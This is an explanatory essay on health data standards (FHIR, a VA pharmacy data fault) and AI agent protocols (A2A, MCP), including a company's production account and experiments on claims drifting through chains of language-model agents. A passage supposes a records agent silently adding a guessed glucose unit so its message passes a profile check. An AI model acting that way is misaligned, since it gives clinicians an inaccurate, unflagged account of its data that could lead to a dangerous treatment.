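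The study may well have underestimated the problem. Companies volunteered and chose their own fictional patients, and the researchers expected more errors in real records. They recommended that receiving software tolerate harmless differences, such as the 12 telephone number formats in the documents. But they noted that even the best engineering could not reliably fill in missing data or resolve conflicting statements. SMART Health IT's *C-CDAs* later pointed out that people often could not do so either.

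Many of the same problems persisted. The Sequoia Project, a nonprofit that supports health data exchange, began testing document content in February 2018. *How Carequality, The Sequoia Project, and eHealth Exchange Support the Interoperable Exchange* lists the industry's remaining difficulties, including optional elements, inconsistent terminology and ambiguous specifications.

### FHIR and its profiles

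In 2011 an HL7 task force asked what a good standard would look like if the organization started from scratch. Grieve (2011), in *Letter to RFH Readers*, answered that it would be "focused entirely on the web". His proposal became FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which divides a health record into small parts called resources, such as a patient, an observation or a request for medication. A program can fetch one resource over the web without downloading a whole document.

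In *Resources For Health* (2011), Grieve explained that he had wanted to keep the work on meaning but move the model's complexity out of the messages and into the definitions behind them, so that most programmers would not have to deal with it. In Health Intersections' *Question* (2014), a reader doubted that this would be enough and asked whether FHIR was only "another way to slice the elephant", since the complexity of medicine would not go away.

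The glucose result supports the reader's suspicion. FHIR accepts the following observation, even though it has no unit and doesn't identify a patient:

```
{
  "resourceType": "Observation",
  "status": "final",
  "code": { "text": "Glucose" },
  "valueQuantity": { "value": 5.5 }
}
```

FHIR's designers left most fields optional because a standard for every country and specialty can't make many of them compulsory. They expected each community to add stricter rules in a profile. FHIR's own profile for body weight, for example, requires a unit and accepts only grams, kilograms or pounds. A profile for glucose could require a LOINC code and a UCUM unit. Software can then check each result against the profile and flag a missing unit before the result reaches a doctor. But two systems that both support FHIR may follow different profiles, so a result that one accepts can lack something the other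 requires.

FHIR also handles local additions better than version 2 did. A sender can add an extension for information that the standard doesn't cover. If the extension changes the meaning of the rest of the resource, the sender must mark it as a modifier, and a receiver that doesn't recognize the modifier must not process the resource as if the modifier were absent. FIPA's "X-" fields had no such protection, because a receiver could always ignore them.

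A FHIR message can supply all four things that the message about the bicycle brakes lacked. A medication request must state whether it is a proposal, a plan or an order, which covers intent. A diagnosis can carry a label such as "provisional" or "confirmed", which gives a rough measure of confidence. Codes and units provide context. An observation can name the person or organization that made it, and a separate Provenance resource can record its history. The basic standard makes all of these optional except the intent of a request.

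By 2025, US regulation had made FHIR part of everyday exchange. Certified record systems had to offer a FHIR interface by the end of 2022, and a 2024 federal rule requires many health insurers to provide one by January 2027. The government also lists the data that certified interfaces must cover. Most American systems use FHIR release 4, from 2019, although HL7 published release 5 in 2023.

In 2014, 23% of hospitals at least sometimes found, sent, received and integrated records electronically. By 2023, 70% did, according to *Raising the Bar on Interoperability*, from ONC, the US agency that coordinates health information technology. Doctors have benefited less than these figures suggest. *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians*, a national survey, found that fewer than a third often received outside information automatically, and many of those who did said it was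 hard to find or use. Neither source separates FHIR from older methods, so they can't be used to determine how much FHIR has improved exchange.

Researchers who pool records from many hospitals have similar trouble. When the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) built a database of American patients during the pandemic, hospitals already used several incompatible research formats. *Research informatics and the COVID-19 pandemic* describes how N3C accepted data in four of them and converted everything to a single format. Conversion puts every result in the same table, but it doesn't supply information that a hospital never sent. *Data quality considerations for evaluating COVID-19 treatments using real world data* reports that the quality and availability of data varied widely between health systems.

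Some missing units can be worked out from a large pool of results. If a hospital sends 10,000 glucose results without units, it almost certainly used mmol/L if most lie between 4 and 8, and mg/dL if most lie between 70 and 140. A doctor who receives one result has no distribution to compare it with, and may need to act before anyone can ask the laboratory.

### Wrong drug identifiers at Veterans Affairs

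Anyone who checks for a missing unit can see that it is missing, but a wrong code is harder to notice because it can be a valid code for something else. This happened at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs one of the country's largest health systems. Its Office of Inspector General (OIG) described the case in *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024).

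In October 2020 the VA began replacing its old record system with one from the company now called Oracle Health. By 2023 five sites had switched, while 166 medical centers still used the old system. Veterans can seek care at any of them, so the two systems had to share prescription information, which they did through a central database called the Health Data Repository.

Every medication in the VA has a number called a VA Unique Identifier, or VUID. When a doctor at a new site prescribed a drug, the new system sent its VUID to the repository in an HL7 message. If the patient later visited an older site and a doctor there prescribed something else, the old system fetched the VUID and checked for allergies, duplicate prescriptions and dangerous interactions between the two drugs.

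The fault arose at the VA's mail-order pharmacy, which fills about 80% of outpatient prescriptions. When the pharmacy processed two or more prescriptions together, an error in Oracle Health's code could attach the wrong VUID to the message. Different drugs then reached the repository under the same VUID. Patients received the correct drugs by mail, and the new system's own records were accurate, but the copies that the older sites used were wrong.

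A false drug warning exposed the fault on March 31, 2023. A provider at an older site prescribed a drug for a patient who had previously visited a new site, and the system warned that the drug would interact with one the patient already took. Staff knew the two drugs did not interact. VA specialists traced the warning to the repository the same day, and Oracle Health corrected the code on April 7. By then the new sites had been sending wrong identifiers for almost two and a half years.

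It is probably no coincidence that a false alarm led to the discovery. Suppose a patient takes the blood thinner warfarin, but the repository lists it under a vitamin's number. A doctor at an older site then prescribes a drug that can cause severe bleeding when taken with warfarin. The system compares the new drug with the vitamin and finds nothing wrong, so it shows no warning and nobody has a reason to investigate.

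The correction applied only to new prescriptions. In December 2023, the data of about 120,000 patients still contained wrong identifiers. About 67,000 of them had received care and prescriptions at older sites, and the VA did not know whether any had been harmed. Its pharmacy council had withdrawn a request that Oracle Health send corrected data, because the affected prescriptions would expire by April 2024.

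The investigation found other faults in the same connection. Some prescriptions and allergies never reached the repository, others arrived twice, and drugs that patients had stopped taking could still appear as active. The VA could not determine which patients these faults had affected, so it treated everyone with a prescription or a recorded allergy at a new site as at risk. This group numbered roughly 250,000. About 190,000 had a prescription and 126,000 had an allergy, including 68,000 who had both.

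One of these patients needed daily prednisone because a brain injury had left the body unable to produce enough cortisol. In spring 2023 the patient entered a residential program at an older site. The latest prednisone prescription was missing from the data that the pharmacist there used, so it looked as if the patient had finished the drug months earlier. On the fifth day the patient felt faint, had trouble concentrating, and told a nurse, "I need more prednisone." The prescription was on the patient's own phone. The patient went by ambulance to an emergency room for the drug and returned that evening.

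Staff had missed another sign that the data were unreliable. When a nurse practitioner entered the patient's medications on the first day, the system incorrectly warned of a drug interaction, and the nurse practitioner overrode the warning. Overriding it was reasonable for a drug the patient already took, but people who see frequent false warnings can learn to ignore correct ones.

The test plan covered the transfer from the new system to the repository, but nobody had tested whether accurate information then reached doctors at the older sites. Saltzer and colleagues' file-transfer example has the same gap. A tester could have prescribed a known drug at a new site and looked it up at an older one, but this would have revealed the fault only if the test included two prescriptions in the same mail order.

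Until the wrong data expired, the VA asked staff at the older sites to check for interactions by hand. Some veterans take 10 to 20 medications or more. For a veteran taking 20, a new prescription means 20 possible interactions to look up. The VA had no process to confirm that staff were doing these checks.

### What an AI agent might do with the same message

AI agents can run into every problem in this history. If a protocol makes a field optional, some developers will leave it empty, and if a test rewards correct structure, they will build to pass the test. A valid identifier can refer to the wrong drug in a message between agents, just as it did at the VA. Profiles offer a partial remedy. Two companies can agree on the fields for a particular task, which is much easier than agreeing on a model of all medicine, and ordinary software can then enforce those fields.

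Agents also have some advantages over the older systems. A language model can read a document's text as well as its codes, so it may notice that one refers to penicillin and the other to codeine. It can also ask the laboratory's agent for a missing unit in plain language, and such questions helped the model in Fleming and colleagues' tests. A version 2 interface had no comparable way to ask what a number meant, so engineers had to settle such details in advance.

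The comparison fails when an agent fills in a missing unit without asking. Given a glucose result of 5.5 with no unit, conventional software will usually display the number as it is or reject it, unless a programmer has set a default unit. A language model may add a plausible unit. It would probably choose mmol/L and be right, since hardly any patient could survive a level of 5.5 mg/dL, and that success could make guessing units look safe.

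A result of 25 without a unit is much more dangerous. If the unit is mmol/L, the result equals about 450 mg/dL, which is very high, and the patient may need insulin. If the unit is mg/dL, the result is very low, and the patient needs sugar at once; insulin could kill them. Both readings are medically possible, so general medical knowledge is not enough to tell which is correct. Knowing which country the laboratory is in would help, but the message may not include that either.

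The guess may also be impossible to detect later. Suppose a records agent adds "mmol/L" to the 25 and sends the result to a treatment agent. The result looks complete, so the treatment agent has no reason to doubt that the unit came from the laboratory. A profile that requires a unit would not catch the guess, because the message now has one. It could even encourage the records agent to guess so that its message passes. To prevent this, the profile would also have to require the source of the unit, and the treatment agent's software would have to send any inferred unit back to the laboratory for confirmation.

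## What A2A and MCP messages carry

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that lets an AI agent find another agent, give it a task and get a result back, even if different companies built the two. Google introduced it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. Anthropic introduced MCP (Model Context Protocol) in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

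By then A2A had the commercial support that FIPA never got. More than 150 organizations backed it, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), and companies were running it in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had built support for it into their cloud services. The project reported the number of backers itself, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) had already given the same number in April. An organization can also back a protocol without sending many messages through it.

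### The fields of an A2A message

Suppose the bicycle factory's logistics agent uses A2A to tell the purchasing agent about the brakes. The agent that starts an exchange is the client, and the agent that answers is the server. Under version 1.0, the client's message could look like this:

```
{
  "messageId": "msg-7f31",
  "contextId": "ctx-204",
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "parts": [
    { "text": "Supplier B can deliver 400 units by Friday." }
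  ],
  "referenceTaskIds": ["task-88"]
}
```

Here `task-88` is an earlier task in which the purchasing agent planned the week's orders. A version 1.0 message can have eight fields, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists:

| Field | What it holds | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| `messageId` (required) | A unique identifier for the message | None of the four properties, but it helps to detect duplicates |
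| `role` (required) | Whether the client or the server sent the message | None of the four |
| `parts` (required) | Text, files, links or structured data | All four, if the sender writes them in |
| `contextId` | The conversation that the message belongs to | Context, in the form of earlier exchanges |
| `taskId` | The task that the message belongs to | Context |
| `referenceTaskIds` | Other tasks that bear on the message | Context, and a hint of intent |
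| `metadata` | Any extra labels and values | All four, if both sides agree on the labels |
| `extensions` | The optional additions that the message uses | None directly, but it can tell the receiver how to read the metadata |

The `role` field has only two usable values, `ROLE_USER` for messages from client to server and `ROLE_AGENT` for messages from server to client. The logistics agent therefore counts as the "user", although no person wrote the message. The purchasing agent identifies the sender from the connection's credentials. It learns about the sales desk only if the logistics agent mentions it in the text or metadata.

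Nothing in an A2A message works like a performative. "Supplier B can deliver 400 units by Friday" and "Order 400 units from Supplier B" would arrive through the same operation, Send Message, and the purchasing agent could open a new task for either one. Fleming and colleagues argue that A2A's task requests, results and status updates already correspond to different speech acts. This is true of much of what a server sends back, but it doesn't help the server tell a client's report from an order.

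The message also has no field for the date it was sent. A2A timestamps each change in a task's status, but a message outside a task has no timestamp unless the sender adds one. If the purchasing agent reads "by Friday" after a weekend outage, it may plan for the wrong Friday.

A2A leaves even the handling of duplicate messages partly to the application. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets a server use the message identifier to detect repeats but doesn't require it, so a client that resends an order may still place it twice.

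The `metadata` field accepts anything. The logistics agent could add `"confidence": 0.7`, but the purchasing agent would have to guess what the 0.7 measured. An extension, which is a published set of rules with its own identifier, can define what a label in the metadata means. The server lists the extensions it supports, and the client uses the `A2A-Extensions` header to name the ones it wants. A server can make an extension compulsory, in which case it must reject requests from clients that don't declare support for it. This resembles FHIR's rule that a receiver must not ignore a modifier.

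Extensions can't add fields to the message, so their data has to go in places such as the metadata. Some work like FHIR's profiles. The A2A Protocol documentation suggests a healthcare extension with stricter rules for every part of a message that contains patient information. Two bicycle companies could write a profile that requires a unit with every quantity.

### Agent Cards and task states

Before the logistics agent sends anything, it has to find the purchasing agent and learn how to reach it. A2A handles this with the Agent Card, a file in which the operator lists the agent's name, address, login methods and skills. Each skill has a description in ordinary language and can include example requests.

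In version 1.0 of A2A, the fields for a skill's inputs and outputs contain only media types, such as plain text or JSON, although Yuan and colleagues write that each capability on a card includes clear definitions of its inputs and outputs. The purchasing agent's card can therefore state that the agent accepts JSON, but it can explain that quantities mean pairs of brakes only in the free-text description.

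Digital signatures on cards are optional. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation warns that "an unsigned agent card is a suggestion", because a client can't assume that the agent described on the card really published it. A signature would show who published the card, but not whether the agent is any good at the skills listed there.

A server can answer a client's request with a message or open a task, which moves through a set of states. Suppose the purchasing agent asks the logistics agent to find 400 brakes. The task starts as `submitted` and becomes `working`. The request doesn't specify single brakes or pairs, so the logistics agent changes the state to `input required` and asks which. The purchasing agent replies "pairs", the task returns to `working`, and it ends as `completed`. If the logistics agent had needed a login for Supplier B's system, it could have used `auth required`. A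 task can also end as `failed`, `canceled` or `rejected`.

These states are A2A's closest equivalent to FIPA's performatives. A server setting a task to `rejected` is much like a FIPA agent sending a refusal, and ordinary software can read the state without a language model. But the states describe the work's progress and give little information about the quality of its result. The state `completed` means the logistics agent considers the job finished, whether it counted the brakes itself or copied a figure from an email.

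A finished task accepts no more messages. To ask later where the figure came from, the purchasing agent has to open a new task in the same conversation and refer to the old one. The logistics agent may still have its history of the conversation, but servers can delete old conversations, and the specification only recommends that they document when they do so.

### Tools and opaque agents

The relationship in MCP is simpler. A server publishes a list of tools, each with a description and an input schema, and an agent calls the ones it needs. The purchasing agent could call a warehouse's `check_stock` tool with a part number and get back the number 400.

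Yuan and colleagues point out that a schema ensures only that the call has the right form. A `book_flight` tool may accept a valid request even though the agent and the tool's developer have different ideas of what a booking includes. The same problem could affect `check_stock`, which might or might not count brakes already promised to another customer.

When a purchasing agent calls a tool, it at least knows what it asked and where the answer came from. If it asks another agent about stock, that agent may check a database, search its email or ask a third agent, and then reply with one sentence. The purchasing agent has let the other agent choose the sources, so it needs more information about the answer, but an A2A message has no dedicated field for that information.

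This is partly deliberate. One of A2A's guiding principles is opaque execution, meaning agents can work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists data privacy and intellectual property as the benefits. Supplier B could let the factory's agent ask about stock without revealing how it sets prices or which other customers are waiting for brakes. It could also replace the language model behind its agent without asking the factory to change anything.

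Under A2A's opacity principle, agents don't have to reveal their internal state, so a receiver can't test whether the sender of a FIPA `inform` believes what it says. Singh's commitments would still work because they are public. A2A doesn't require agents to name their sources, but opacity doesn't prevent them from doing so. The logistics agent can forward the sales desk's email without revealing its own instructions or plans.

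### Who counts as an active customer

*What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes what A2A left to developers at Eon, a company that sells a cloud data platform. Eon's assistant, Buzz, answers questions about a business from sources such as its customer database, support desk and call transcripts. A central agent, the orchestrator, picks a specialist for each question and puts the reply together. About 20 specialists run inside the same service as the orchestrator, so they need no protocol to communicate with it.

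Three kinds of agent had to run elsewhere. One investigates technical faults and holds production credentials that Buzz should not have. Another, the Eon agent, manages the definitions of a company's tables and metrics, and its developers release it on their own schedule. The third kind is agents that Eon's customers build themselves. Eon could have written its own connections for the first two, but not for customers' agents, whose code it will never see, so it needed a contract that neither side had written for the other.

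Agent Cards worked well for adding new agents. A customer's administrator enters an address and credentials, Buzz reads the card, and the next question can go to the new agent. Buzz turns the card's descriptions and examples into a tool that the orchestrator can choose. An agent's description therefore determines how much work it gets, which gives developers a reason to exaggerate. Eon added a switch that lets an administrator stop the orchestrator from picking an agent while still allowing users to request it by name.

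The card did not help establish who was asking. In the data that Buzz searches, "active customer" can legitimately mean different things to different teams and regions. Suppose a company's sales team counts all 1,200 customers with signed contracts, while its support team counts only the 900 who logged in this month. A salesperson asks Buzz how many active customers there are, and Buzz passes the question to the Eon agent. If the question arrives under Buzz's own service account, the Eon agent can't tell which definition to use. It might give the salesperson the support team's count of 900.

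A2A has no standard field for the person behind a request. Eon's team put the user's identity in the context identifier, which now has the form `ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}`. The Eon agent splits the identifier to recover the user, then reads the company's definitions with that user's access token. Because anyone could write a colleague's name into an identifier, the agent uses the token to limit what it can read to what the token's owner may see.

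The version 1.0 specification advises clients not to create their own context identifiers unless they understand how the server will process them. Under its other rules, a server can accept a client's identifier or reject it with an error, and can use it to look up a conversation or to load earlier messages into its model. The server does not have to look for a user's name inside the identifier. Schifter acknowledges that the method works because Eon controls both ends. It therefore does not extend to the customers' agents that made A2A necessary.

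A name placed inside a context identifier can also be lost when another system sits between the two agents. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, documents a chain of brokers that forward A2A tasks. Each broker creates its own context identifier and records which previous identifier it matches, so a name inside the first identifier would not reach the second broker. When MuleSoft's brokers need to remember a conversation, they instead get the user's identity from the login process.

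Eon later added a counter to the identifier in that field. A remote agent keeps the history of a conversation and eventually runs out of room in its context window, the amount of text its model can read at once. Eon's team saw conversations that worked for 20 minutes and then began to fail. A2A has no signal that an agent's context is full and the conversation should restart, so Buzz changes the counter, and the remote agent treats the next message as a new conversation with the same user.

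### A provenance extension for Buzz

Missing provenance caused the largest problem. If the Eon agent replies "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week", the reader can't tell which tables it used, how recent they were, what counted as success or whether the figure came from a sample. The orchestrator received only the text and repeated the number as fact.

Eon's team wrote an A2A extension called DataContext to fix this. It adds a structured record to the message's metadata, with:

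- the query that the agent ran,
- the definitions it applied,
- the sources of the data and how fresh each one is,
- a statement of confidence with any caveats,
- flags for data that fall under special rules.

The extension covers three of the four properties. The fourth, intent, matters less here because the agent is answering a question. Buzz displays the record under a "Data source" button, so a reader can inspect the query without asking an analyst. The orchestrator also uses the record to qualify its answer. If one table is an hour old and another is three days old, it bases its warning to the reader on the older table.

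Two of the team's decisions show how hard it is to agree on a format even within one company. Different teams release the agents separately, so an agent sometimes sends a record that the receiver can't fully read. Buzz ignores fields it doesn't know, and if the whole record is unusable, it drops the record without an error and shows only the text. This keeps the assistant running but can bring back the original problem. If the dropped record warned that the data were three days old, the reader sees a number stated with confidence and has no reason to suspect that a warning is missing. A visible note that the provenance had failed to load would take little effort to add.

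The team also removes the rows of results before the record reaches the orchestrator, because the user needs the data and the orchestrator needs only the source of the answer. Removing the rows saves space in the model's context window, but it also prevents the orchestrator from checking the Eon agent's summary against them.

Another of Eon's failures shows how a missing message can lead to a false claim. When a remote agent failed, it often sent an event with an error code but no text. The software that prepared the orchestrator's input tended to discard these events, so the model received neither an answer nor an error and replied from whatever it already had. The team now turns every error into text. With the first version of this fix, the orchestrator kept citing a single old error on later turns until the team told it to try the agent again.

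Schifter would choose A2A again, but writes that it added ways to fail instead of removing them. The connection needed about 400 lines of extra code before production use. Eon is describing its own product and gives no figures for how often answers were wrong before or after the changes. Its account is still useful evidence about the protocol, because a company has little to gain from inventing faults in its own assistant.

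Google's *A2A Extensions* describes a related extension for traceability, which records the steps an agent took in a log called a ResponseTrace. It overlaps with DataContext, but software written for one can't automatically read the other. Schifter notes that a card can give an extension's identifier but there is nowhere to look up what it means, and suggests a public registry. FIPA's `:ontology` field had the same weakness.

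### Two verdicts on A2A

In their survey of 18 protocols, Yuan and colleagues used nine criteria. Three concerned communication (transport, streaming and security), three concerned syntax (schemas, task lifecycles and error handling), and three concerned meaning. The last three were:

- **clarification**, or support for asking what an unclear request means,
- **context alignment**, or support for keeping a shared understanding of the situation,
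- **verification**, or support for checking that a plan or result meets the original intention.

The researchers rated each protocol's support for each criterion as explicit, partial or little. They worked mainly from specifications and stated design goals, and described the ratings as an interpretation of what each protocol emphasizes, not a ranking.

Thirteen of the 18 protocols in the survey explicitly supported transport, but only eight explicitly supported context alignment. More than half had little or no support for clarification, and fewer than a third explicitly supported verification. MCP received the lowest mark on all three criteria for meaning. A2A was one of the highest-rated protocols, with the highest mark for clarification and context alignment and a partial mark for verification.

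Fleming and colleagues are much more critical, arguing that no current protocol lets agents discover, negotiate and lock a shared set of meanings. They class A2A, like MCP, as a standard for the form of messages. In their proposed semantic layer, the logistics agent would first list the vocabularies it supports, with version numbers. The purchasing agent would select one, and both would lock it for the rest of the exchange. If the vocabulary defined a brake order in single units, then before a language model read a message, software could reject or query it for leaving out the unit.

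The two papers disagree mostly because they apply different standards. Yuan and colleagues credit A2A with letting an agent stop and ask a question, which version 1.0 supports through the `input required` state. Fleming and colleagues want the protocol itself to detect that a question is necessary. In the brake example, A2A lets the logistics agent ask "Single brakes or pairs?", but the agent has to notice the ambiguity first.

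Early in their survey, Yuan and colleagues write that current protocols, including A2A, lack a built-in way to ask "Which Springfield do you mean?", but later they use the same request to illustrate how A2A repairs a misunderstanding. The first description fits the specification better, since A2A supplies the state but no rule for when to use it. Eon's experience also suggests that the top mark for context alignment is too high. A context identifier marks two messages as part of the same conversation, but it doesn't define "active customer" in either of them.

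Fleming and colleagues overestimate how much A2A standardizes. Their sample message, labeled "A2A/1.0", has fields for a performative, a sender and a receiver, none of which exist in version 1.0 messages. Their paper cites the earlier version 0.3.0.

Their claim that no protocol negotiates meaning also seems too strong. Yuan and colleagues describe Agora, another protocol in the survey, in which agents use ordinary language to agree on a task's fields, units and expected outcome. The agents save the agreement as a document and identify it by a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the document does. Later messages cite the hash and must follow the document, and an agent can publish a list of the documents it supports. Agora therefore appears to do all three things that Fleming and colleagues found missing. They criticize negotiation in natural language as expensive,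 but Agora's agents can reuse the result many times without consulting a language model again.

### The case for a thin protocol

A2A's designers may still have been right to leave the meaning of business terms out of the core protocol. A protocol that defined "active customer" would have to choose between the sales team's definition and the support team's, and both are correct. People inside the company know which one to use, and they can change it without asking a standards body. HL7 version 3 lacked this flexibility, as Grieve complained.

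Compulsory fields can also make messages worse. The health record companies in D'Amore and colleagues' study built software to pass a validator and paid less attention to what doctors needed. If A2A required a confidence figure with every message, many developers would probably just fill in 0.9. An empty field is better than a number nobody worked out, because it at least shows the receiver that it has to ask.

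A small core is easier to adopt and to keep stable. In August 2026, more than five months after version 1.0 came out, Eon was still running version 0.3. The extension mechanism is the same in both versions, so the team can upgrade without redesigning its provenance record. Eon also didn't need anyone's permission to write that record. Several companies can try different formats, and the A2A project has a process for making successful extensions official.

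Language models strengthen this case because they can ask about meaning in ordinary language. In Fleming and colleagues' flight tests, the proposed layer did just as well without its list of possible values, because noticing that a customer hasn't named an airline requires no special vocabulary. Only the agents at each end can judge whether they have understood each other, so a thicker protocol could not do this for them.

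The same tests also show where a thin protocol does worse. On a sample of ambiguous general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 51% to 35% without the list, barely better than guessing. A model can't clarify which meaning a person intended if it hasn't detected more than one. Asking in free-form language also took almost three model calls for each ambiguous flight request, while the proposed layer needed one.

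There is a convincing case against protocols defining every industry's vocabulary, but they could still include some of what Eon had to add. Eon needed a place for the identity of the person asking and a place for the sources, age and reliability of an answer, and neither requires agreement on what an active customer is. Nearly every business has people with different permissions and data of different ages, so a protocol could standardize where this information goes and leave its contents to the application. FHIR does something similar with its Provenance resource.

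Schifter wants the specification to have a standard place for the asker's identity, and plans to propose the provenance record as a shared extension. Until other developers adopt the extension, an agent that a customer connects to Buzz will usually return an answer without its sources.

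## Claims passed along a chain of five agents

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested a provenance record similar to Eon's in a controlled experiment. They passed unsupported claims through five agents in a row, either as plain text or with fields for source and evidence, and measured how much each claim's meaning changed from the original.

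### The claims and the chains

The claims came from FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 statements labeled using evidence from Wikipedia. Cao and Dou used only claims labeled "not enough info", meaning the evidence neither supports nor contradicts them. Their percentages fit a sample of 500 claims, each run three times. No agent received new evidence, so nothing in the chain could support any detail an agent added.

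Each agent was a separate call to a small open-weight model, with no memory of earlier calls. The five models were Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. Cao and Dou built a same-model chain for each, in which that model did all five stages. In the mixed chain, a claim went from Qwen to Gemma, Llama, Mistral and finally Granite. Every agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although it had nothing to verify the claim with.

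In the text-only condition, an agent saw only the previous agent's summary. In the provenance-aware condition, it received a record containing the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and a history of the earlier stages. The agent had to return the claim and these fields as JSON.

### Sorting outputs by two-way entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Cao and Dou used a language model trained to judge entailment, and compared each output with the original claim in both directions. If the original claim were "Supplier B can deliver 400 brakes by Friday", the categories would work like this:

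| Category | Output entails original? | Original entails output? | Example of an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Yes | Yes | By Friday, Supplier B can deliver 400 brakes |
| Expanded | Yes | No | Supplier B can deliver 400 brakes by Friday from its new warehouse |
| Contracted | No | Yes | Supplier B can deliver 400 brakes |
| Lost | No | No | Supplier B makes bicycle parts |

A check for contradiction comes first. "Supplier B cannot deliver 400 brakes by Friday" goes into a fifth category, contradicted, whatever its entailment scores.

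The judging model returns probabilities, so Cao and Dou had to choose cut-offs. They tried several pairs on 145 outputs that a language model had labeled and a person had corrected, and kept the most accurate pair, 0.65 for contradiction and 0.30 for entailment. The entailment cut-off is so low that an output can count as equivalent even when the judging model gives entailment a probability below 0.5, so the test might sometimes have missed an agent dropping the word "probably" from a claim.

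Two other measures track drift. Unsupported detail accretion is the share of an output's small factual units that neither the original claim nor the evidence entails. "Supplier B can deliver 400 brakes by Friday and has a new warehouse" contains two units, one of them unsupported, so it scores 0.5. Semantic drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between two texts, each converted into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so identical texts score 0.

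### Results after five stages

| At stage five | Same model, text only | Same model, provenance | Mixed, text only | Mixed, provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Expanded | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contracted | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicted | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Lost | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |
| Unsupported added detail | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

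The last row overlaps with the others, because a unit that contradicts the original also counts as unsupported. In the mixed text-only chain, 62% of outputs were classed as expanded, contradicted or lost, close to the 59% for added detail.

In the same-model chains, only 74.73% of text-only outputs were still equivalent after the first stage, so about two thirds of the total loss came from the first rewrite.

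The mixed chain began much better but ended much worse. The share of equivalent outputs was 93.53% after Qwen's turn, 79.27% after Llama's, and 41.60% after Mistral's. Cao and Dou never varied the order, so Mistral may rewrite more than the others, or it may have struggled with text that three other models had already changed. The results therefore don't show that mixing models is harmful in itself.

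The same-model figures can't settle this because they average five models that behaved differently. Qwen's first stage was the same task in both kinds of chain. If Qwen scored about 93.5% on it in both, the other four models must have averaged about 70% for the overall average to be 74.73%.

### How much provenance survived the whole chain

Cao and Dou also checked whether agents preserved the provenance itself. An output passed if it was valid JSON, contained a claim, and had the support status, source, evidence and history that the agent should have passed on. They scored each stage separately, so an agent could pass at stage five even if an earlier agent had failed.

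In the mixed chain, the pass rates at the five stages were 100%, 100%, 99.67%, 64.60% and 99.93%. Between 64.20% and 64.60% of the runs passed at every stage, although the last figure alone makes the chain look almost perfect. The upper limit is the pass rate at the fourth stage, Mistral's. The lower limit is the share left if no run failed twice, since the failure rates of the five stages add up to 35.80%.

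The same-model chains are harder to work out. Their pass rates were 90.51%, 84.32%, 91.92%, 93.57% and 91.45%. If failures at different stages were independent, the share that passed every time would be the product of the five rates:

0.9051 × 0.8432 × 0.9192 × 0.9357 × 0.9145 ≈ 0.60

Independence between stages is doubtful, because these rates also average over five models. Suppose four models always passed and the fifth passed half the time at each stage. The average would be 90% at every stage, and multiplying these averages would suggest that 59% of chains stayed intact. The true share would be about 81%, because every chain from the first four models would be intact. The actual figure is therefore probably above 60%. Without assuming independence, it must lie between 52% and 84%.

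A wrong count of the stages or a JSON error was enough to fail an output, so a failure doesn't always mean that the source disappeared.

### Whether provenance caused the improvement

In the provenance-aware condition, Cao and Dou told the agent that the claim lacked support, put the claim in its own field, and required JSON. They did not test any of these changes separately and left that for future work.

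The support status may have made the models more careful, or the separate field may have turned a writing task into a copying task. In the mixed chain, every output from the first three stages was equivalent to the original and semantic drift was 0.000, which suggests that the models copied the claims almost word for word. The most important comparison missing from the experiment is with a JSON message that has a claim field but no provenance, which might have done just as well if copying explains the result.

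The measures may also have favored the provenance-aware condition. A text-only agent that noticed the lack of evidence could say so only in its summary. If it wrote "There is no confirmation that Supplier B can deliver 400 brakes by Friday", the judging model would probably not count this as equivalent to the original claim, although the caveat is correct. An agent with a support-status field could put the caveat there and leave the claim unchanged.

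*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) came closest to testing the effect of format alone. Agents passed on a work handoff containing 12 facts, such as names, deadlines and prohibitions, over six steps in five formats, none of which had provenance fields. With a very small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, the share of facts retained fell by 21.8 percentage points between the first step and the last in free prose, but by only 4.7 points in JSON with six fixed fields.

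With JSON, the small model dropped facts at the first step while sorting the prose into fields, and only 80% remained. Cao and Dou's agents avoided this loss because the first one received the claim already in its field. Zeng also tried ordinary prose with an instruction to convey every fact and repeat names and numbers exactly. After six steps, this version kept 82% of the facts and JSON kept about 75%, a difference that could be due to chance. A single sentence of instructions might therefore have closed much of the gap that Cao and Dou found. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) similarly found that restrictive prompts and less random output reduced distortion in chains of translations.

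### Larger models copy well but still lose what they rewrite

The experiments with larger models did not repeat Cao and Dou's comparison, but they suggest how it might turn out. When Zeng replaced the small model with the much stronger DeepSeek-v4-flash, every format kept at least 97.3% of the facts after six steps. Asking the model to analyze the handoff at each step made the messages longer but hardly less accurate. With models this capable and a clear instruction to preserve everything, the text-only condition might have done nearly as well as the provenance-aware one.

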